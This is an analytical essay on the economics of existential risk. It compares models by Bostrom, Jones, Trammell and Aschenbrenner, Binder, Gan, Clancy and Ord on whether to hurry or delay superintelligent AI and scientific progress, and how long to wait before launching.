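A cure for ageing that came from biology would let people now alive wait for safer AI, so on the person-affecting view, ageing research and safety work support each other. Critics of the paper complain that it never estimates how likely such a cure is in the next few decades, although the case for hurrying AI depends on there being no other way to save these people's lives. They are right that the likelihood matters, because a 40-year-old who expects good anti-ageing drugs by 2050 has much less reason to risk an early launch than one who expects none.

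### Would people accept the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's argument reckless. He objects first that it considers only people now alive, a surprising choice given how much Bostrom's earlier work did to draw attention to future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, saying that he is leaving the impersonal view for later work and that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. Häggström answers that this lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while others act on them, and that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

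Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly leaves out what they want. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but few people would accept what the 97 per cent threshold implies. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the share of the population expected to die. His simplest model therefore implies that killing 97.1 per cent of people would be acceptable if the rest could then live for 1,400 years.

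The gamble puts people at risk without asking them, whereas a surgeon asks the patient first. Someone could defend it by saying that everyone faces the same risk and would benefit from the same success. That makes it fairer than choosing victims, but it doesn't replace consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone builds superintelligent AI, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

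A vote would not resolve the conflict between age groups, since a healthy majority could choose a delay that old people would not survive. But developers would at least learn from it whether people want the operation. Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers by saying that the outcome will probably be decided by processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question is how people can influence it. That may well be true, but it does not give a developer the right to go ahead.

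The surgery comparison is weakest when it comes to descendants, because a patient's death on the operating table does not prevent all future generations from existing. Many people alive today want their grandchildren to have children, and want humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that old people's concern for young relatives favours waiting and young people's concern for old relatives favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel. This works for relatives who are already alive, but wanting humanity to continue is a reason to wait, and there is no matching reason to hurry.

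Even a modest concern for later generations changes the result. Suppose the starting risk is 20 per cent and safety improves by 10 per cent a year. In the model where every year of life counts equally, the best wait is eight months, which lowers the risk at launch to 19 per cent. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost eleven years, which would lower the risk to about 6 per cent.

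In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He suggested treating it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision, and he thinks it is useful to work out separately what each theory implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for today's public than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave debts to later generations.

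His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. They seem right. A government that spends 1 per cent of its budget on later generations is closer to the person-affecting view than to the impersonal one, but it may still reject a one-in-five risk of human extinction.

Readers also pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. If whoever controlled the AI enslaved everyone else, people might live for centuries in misery, which would be worse than an ordinary death. Bostrom mentions only the opposite possibility, that misaligned AI might leave some people alive. He thinks this could raise the acceptable risk of misalignment even further, but whether it does depends on how the survivors would live.

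### Wealth or longer life?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones reaches a similar result about longevity from a model that also includes wealth. He supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year that people use it. He says he made up these figures to illustrate the trade-off.

He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of about $40,000. Another year of using AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra spending, so at some point they should stop using AI.

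How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. People should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times as rich and would have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, then for either value of γ they should not use the AI at all.

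The difference arises because, with γ at 2, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life. On Jones's scale, life in the United States today is worth 6 and life with infinite consumption is worth 7, only a sixth more. That gain is too small to justify much risk.

Longer life has no such limit. In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI, and a successful launch might also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

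| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Unlimited wealth, same lifespan | Unlimited wealth, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, doubling the lifespan matters far more than making wealth unlimited. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk can be compared directly, because both raise the chance of staying alive. His discounting keeps the acceptable risk well below Bostrom's. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an expected 100 years of life have a present value of about 50 years and an expected 200 have a present value of about 67, so the longer life alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction.

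In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this view would justify more caution.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who are born later. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls as he gives more weight to the future, from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2 and unlimited wealth. But if AI also doubles the lifespan, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too.

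This need not contradict the case for putting safety first on the impersonal view, because the model compares only adopting the AI now with never adopting it. If the same AI could be ready fifty years later at a lower risk, later generations would still get their longer lives, and only the people who died in the meantime would miss out. Over a future of 100,000 years, losing fifty years of doubled lifespans would reduce the total value by less than a tenth of one per cent.

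Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still reduce the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include such pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best choice. After he corrected it, a pause was the best choice in some cases where the original results had not shown this.

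## Can faster progress shorten the dangerous period?

The case for delaying a beneficial technology to make humanity safer assumes that the delay itself adds little danger. Some economists doubt this. Nuclear weapons already exist, and somebody could use them in any extra year spent at the present level of technology. If better technology eventually brings safety, faster progress might shorten the dangerous period.

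### Less time at each dangerous stage

In the simplest model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity has to pass through every level of technology, and the risk from each is the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent there. For example, a level that carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year and lasts 50 years has a cumulative risk of nearly 10 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the level lasts 25 years and the risk is about 5 per cent.

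Even if the next stage is more dangerous, humanity will reach it anyway, and faster progress means entering and leaving it sooner. Going back to the technology of 1924 might lower the yearly risk, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

In this model, if technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. If it does become safe enough, faster progress improves humanity's chance of surviving until then. Stopping progress permanently makes catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk eventually adds up.

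*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online discussion of the argument, includes the objection that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and about to become very high. If humanity stopped developing technology while the risk was 0.01 per cent a year, it could expect to last 10,000 years. Continuing might mean a century at 1 per cent a year, which gives a 37 per cent chance of reaching safety. If the safe future lasted 100,000 years, continuing would be worth about 37,000 years on average, clearly more than stopping. If it lasted only 20,000 years, stopping would be better, though nobody has shown how to stop technology for 10,000 years.

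The model also assumes that everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous, but other safeguards improve over time at a rate that faster research doesn't change. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the safeguards never catch up and the chance is zero. So whether faster progress is safe depends on whether the safeguards speed up with it.

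### Why richer societies might become safer

In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argues that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk might therefore rise and then fall, as pollution has in some industrial countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

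In his original model, workers produce either consumption goods, C, or safety, H. The yearly risk is:

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ̄ is a constant, ε is how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β is how strongly safety work lowers it. If ε and β are equal, doubling both consumption and safety output leaves the risk unchanged, and the risk falls only if society moves workers into safety. If ε is much larger than β, even a large shift of workers may not be enough, and Aschenbrenner accepts that catastrophe might then be unavoidable.

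The later version with Philip Trammell is simpler. Let A be the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x the share of it that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by leaving dangerous technology unused. The yearly risk is now:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A doubles the risk when people consume everything. But if they keep their consumption at its old level, x falls to ½ and the risk becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was.

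Four conditions produce the rise and fall. The last involves γ, which Jones also uses to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| Condition | What it means | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| α > 0 | Without more safety measures, better technology is more dangerous | Progress never raises the risk |
| β > α | People can lower the risk by spending all the gains from new technology on safety | Only falling consumption can make people safe |
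| β > 1 | The first sacrifices for safety achieve more than later ones | Returns to safety spending do not diminish |
| γ > 1 | Extra consumption loses value quickly | Catastrophe is certain eventually |

A society that chooses sensibly gives up consumption until the loss from giving up a little more would equal the value of the added safety. At first it gives up nothing, and the risk rises as technology improves. Later its sacrifices grow fast enough to bring the risk down. If γ is exactly 1, the risk still falls, but only in inverse proportion to time. As much danger is then added between years 200 and 400 as between years 100 and 200, and the total grows without limit.

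The society in the model doesn't need to care much about distant generations. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main illustration, it discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, technology grows at 2 per cent a year, γ is 1.5, and the present risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. With these values, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving forever.

This illustration gives little support to the idea that humanity will be safe after fifty years. The existential risk over the next fifty years is about 7 per cent, out of a total of 35 per cent, so most of the danger comes later. In the long run, the risk falls by only 0.4 per cent of its value each year. Under the illustration's formula, the risk would take about 1,200 years after its peak to fall to 0.1 per cent per century.

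A temporary burst of speed would also help only modestly. If technology jumped forward by ten years today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk of the next fifty years by 15 per cent, with no change in the pace of technology, would raise it by about the same amount. A permanent change would help far more. If technology grew twice as fast forever, the chance of survival would rise from 65 to at least 80 per cent.

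About sixty years after the peak, people in the illustration give up half of what they could consume for safety. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also targets smaller disasters, but even a broader count would probably be far below half.

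Some evidence suggests that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Most of this spending protects the people who pay for it. Preventing human extinction mainly protects others, so spending on it may not rise in the same way.

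### Would people buy enough safety?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls the growth argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but raises several objections to its original version. One is that the argument wrongly treats consumption as the source of risk. Burning more fuel does warm the planet, but the dangers that worry Ord most come from knowing how to build pathogens and intelligent machines. Technology also helps produce both goods and safety in Aschenbrenner's equations, so results about consumption may not apply to technology.

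*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a series of posts on the model, defends the original choice by arguing that a design does no damage until somebody builds it. A society could, for example, know how to make nuclear weapons without making any. This defence is reasonable for weapons that need large factories, but much weaker for a pathogen that a few people could make from published instructions.

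The later version largely avoids the problem, because technology now raises the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe this model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. That seems right about the equations, but it does not address his point that safety research can create new dangers, as with the technology for deflecting asteroids. The condition that β is greater than α assumes that people can always buy enough safety with the gains from progress, and nobody has measured either number.

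Thorstad's other main objection is that governments will spend too little on a public good that mostly benefits future people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster progress.

The figures from their illustration give an estimate of the size of this problem. If the world consisted of 25 equal countries, each counting only the danger to its own people, the risk would keep rising for about 150 years instead of 25, and humanity's chance of surviving forever would fall from 65 per cent to about 1 per cent. Doubling the rate of growth would still raise that chance to roughly 10 per cent. Neglect of safety therefore weakens the hope that wealth will make people safe more than it weakens the claim that faster growth helps.

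Rivalry could break the link between wealth and caution. One participant in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that governments pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich their citizens are. Companies may behave similarly. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a certain market size, the firms keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it increases or reduces the danger depends on the size of the market.

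### When new technology is itself the danger

Faster progress helps less if the danger comes from inventing something rather than from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this transition risk by making the yearly risk proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each invention carries a fixed risk, so doing the same experiments in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles. If ζ is one half, doubling the pace cuts the total risk by about 30 per cent.

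A faster pace can be safer than this if society responds sensibly to danger. In the model, once people have begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the figures used earlier. This result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as testing sewage for new viruses does. The assumption fails for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own.

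When a stage of technology carries both kinds of risk, one speed of passing through it gives the lowest total risk. Suppose that taking 50 years carries a 5 per cent state risk and a 1.25 per cent transition risk, and that each doubling of the pace halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk. The total risk is then about 6.25 per cent over 50 years, 5 per cent over 25 years, and 6.25 per cent again over 12.5 years.

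Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of their December 2025 version that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high. Some readers have gone much further. *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post from 2PM, concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger, although it also reproduces a passage from the paper explaining that the safest rate can be finite. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, uses the model to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But the paper's results about speed concern technology as a whole, not a policy of slowing AI while medicine and pandemic detection continue at their usual pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technology.

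### How long to wait for a rescuer that might kill everyone

In 2021, Damon Binder set out a simple rule for a single dangerous technology, such as superintelligent AI, that could also remove other dangers. Let P be the risk that launching the technology kills everyone, and let m be the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. The rule assumes that a successful launch makes humanity safe forever, and that safety research lowers P at a continuous rate s, so after t years it has fallen from P₀ to P₀e^(−st).

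To be saved, humanity must survive the wait and then survive the launch. The chance of both is:

e^(−mt) × (1 − P₀e^(−st))

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk by sP for each year of delay. It also exposes humanity to the other dangers, but that matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m(1 − P). The best moment is when the two are equal:

sP = m(1 − P), which gives P = m/(m + s)

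If P is already lower than this, people should launch at once. The table shows the best waiting time when the launch risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. Launching immediately would give a 90 per cent chance of survival in every case.

| Other risk per year (m) | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 46 years | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 33 years | 2.0% | 94.9% |
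| 0.2% | 19 years | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| 0.5% | 2 years | 9.1% | 90.0% |

Doubling the other risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent shortens the optimal wait by about 13 years. But choosing the wrong date has little effect on the chance of survival. If the other risk is 0.1 per cent, waiting 50 years instead of the optimal 33 lowers that chance only from 94.9 to 94.3 per cent.

The model treats every successful launch as equally good and as the end of all danger. It assumes that safety research never slows down and that the other risks stay constant, although people may invent new weapons during the wait. It also leaves out everyone who dies of ordinary causes in the meantime, whereas Bostrom's 2026 timing model applies similar reasoning to the death rate of people now alive.

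Launching looks especially attractive if we assume that a successful AI would make humanity completely safe. If it reduced the other risk only from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent a year, people who wanted humanity to last as long as possible should wait about 65 years to launch it, instead of 33.

Binder also points out that selfish decision-makers will launch too early. In this model, a government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1 per cent a year would accept a launch risk of almost 17 per cent. He warns that sharing a safety technique might raise the danger by making a launch just safe enough to tempt such a government. This cannot happen if the risk is falling steadily, because the government would soon launch at 17 per cent even without the technique. It could happen if progress came in jumps. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent might prompt a launch just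 before a breakthrough that would have cut it to 2 per cent.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses rough guesses to weigh the same considerations. He puts the risk from launching a superintelligent AI in 2022 at 50 per cent, and thinks each year of research might remove about one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 per cent a year, so they give almost no reason to hurry. Even together, all the other dangers in Ord's estimates add less than 0.1 per cent a year.

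On those figures, people should wait about fifty years, until researchers have solved the problem. But this assumes that research removes one percentage point of risk every year. If it instead removed 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the first year's reduction would still be one percentage point, but the best wait would be about 130 years. Two forecasts that are almost identical for next year can therefore lead to launch dates eighty years apart.

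McAleese also lists ways delay could make the launch itself more dangerous. Computing power might build up and allow a sudden jump in capability, or a war might lead governments to take more risks.

Delay can also fail to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes slowing down from pausing. Slower progress spreads the same advances over more time, so people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer, while the risk from each advance stays the same. A pause stops the risk from new advances, but existing systems remain dangerous. In either case, the extra time reduces the danger only if researchers use it to find better protection.

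Gan gives an example in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk that people permanently lose control. If the developer does safety research first and then advances AI at the original pace, the risk falls to 8 per cent. The developer can keep that pace after the delay because computing power keeps growing, so the later work needs a smaller share of it.

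In this example, if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy would let a regulator keep a promise both to cap the monthly risk and to limit the delay to a year. The 75 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research.

### When does faster science stop paying?

AI companies do much of their research outside universities, but most fundamental biology still depends on the scientific system that governments and charities fund. Clancy, who wrote his study while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, asks whether a philanthropist should try to speed up that system, given that its discoveries may also help people design deadlier viruses.

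He first estimates how much an average dollar spent on science adds to future incomes and health. In his preferred model, that dollar does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then adds a period in which new biological weapons kill people more often, and asks how bad that period would have to be to cancel the benefits.

If there is no danger to civilisation as a whole, the new weapons would have to kill about 0.15 per cent of the world's people each year, or about 12 million, to justify holding back science. The forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply far fewer deaths. On this comparison, even frequent and terrible biological attacks would not justify slowing it.

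Including the risk of extinction changes the answer. The tournament's experts estimated a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. With the experts' figures, one version of Clancy's model implies that people should not speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of life at today's level. That threshold is low, because the future would be worth 400 such years even if existential risk stayed at 20 per cent per century forever.

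If the threshold rises in proportion, it is about 14,000 years for the superforecasters. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, the future is worth about 10,000 years, which is below the threshold, so faster science would still be worthwhile. Lowering the risk to 0.1 per cent per century raises the future's value to about 100,000 years, and faster science would no longer be worthwhile. Believing that humanity will become very safe can therefore make a person more reluctant to speed up science now.

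This reluctance makes sense only if faster science adds to the danger instead of shortening the dangerous period. If, at the present pace, terrorists could make a deadly new virus from 2040 and scientists would have a reliable defence in 2060, the dangerous period would last 20 years. If all science went twice as fast from 2026, the dates would be 2033 and 2043, and the period would last 10 years. But if AI companies were going to produce the defence in 2060 regardless, faster biology would extend the period to 27 years. Clancy takes both possibilities seriously but leans towards the superforecasters' estimates, which favour faster science.

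### Does progress bring the end forward too?

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord imagines a short burst that leaves every kind of progress a year ahead of where it would have been. If life keeps getting better, people in each later year will be better off than they would have been without the burst. Ord argues that the burst's overall value depends on whether it also makes humanity's end come a year earlier.

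Suppose a burst of progress puts humanity one year ahead, and life at the end of human history is ten times as good as it is now. If something unrelated to progress fixes the date of the end, the burst replaces one year at today's level with an extra year at the final level, a gain worth nine years at today's level. If the end comes when humanity reaches a certain point in its development, the burst also makes the end come a year earlier. People then live through all the same later stages, but humanity loses one year at today's level.

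If these were the only two possibilities and they were equally likely, the burst would still be worth four present years on average. Ord is more worried about how little we know, and a small effect on the chance of extinction could easily reverse the result. If the future is worth 100,000 present years, adding 0.009 percentage points to the risk would cancel even the full gain of nine years, while lowering the risk by the same amount would double that gain. The arguments about growth, launch dates and biology therefore matter far more than the ordinary benefits of arriving a year early.

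People who discount the future could ignore a loss at the end of history, because the benefits of progress come first. *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?* quotes Ord describing this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". His objection is weaker on the person-affecting view, since people now alive get the cure sooner and the last generation bears the loss. But anyone who cares at all about later people needs a better defence of progress than discounting the future.

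### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

People who doubt that faster progress in general is safe can still support differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk more than changing the pace of all research, and McAleese recommends this approach. It also avoids part of Ord's problem, because developing a defence earlier need not bring any weapon forward.

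The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them eventually do. Suppose that advanced nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligent AI a 10 per cent risk, but that a successful AI would make nanotechnology safe. If AI comes first, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent. But if the delay gave researchers time to halve the risk from AI, the chance would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.3 per cent, and the order would hardly matter.

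An old objection is that people can't tell the two kinds of technology apart. In his 1955 essay, which Clancy also quotes, von Neumann wrote that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that if research were divided into useful and harmful subjects, the division would probably break down within a decade, and that even military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. Mousepox research, asteroid deflection and Nielsen's complaint that work on AI alignment also makes AI more capable all support his view.

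Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if powerful AI is coming soon. This is a good answer when a defence is coming. If a weapon would arrive ten years before the defence against it, delaying the weapon by five years halves the time people are unprotected. If no defence is coming, the delay only postpones the danger.

The objection also applies to some research more than to other research. Studying how a virus spreads can help both doctors and terrorists, but an air filter can't make anyone ill. Things close to finished products, such as filters, protective clothing and food stores, are easier to classify than basic science. They are also easier to speed up than dangerous research is to slow down. One government can pay for better filters on its own, whereas banning a dangerous experiment may move it to another country.

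*Safe Stasis Fallacy* warns against assuming that society would stay the same if technology stood still, but it also says that stagnation is not always more dangerous than progress. People have to compare the risks in each case. A cure for ageing is hard to compare this way because it neither defends against weapons nor obviously helps anyone build them. However, an early cure would make it easier to wait for safer AI.
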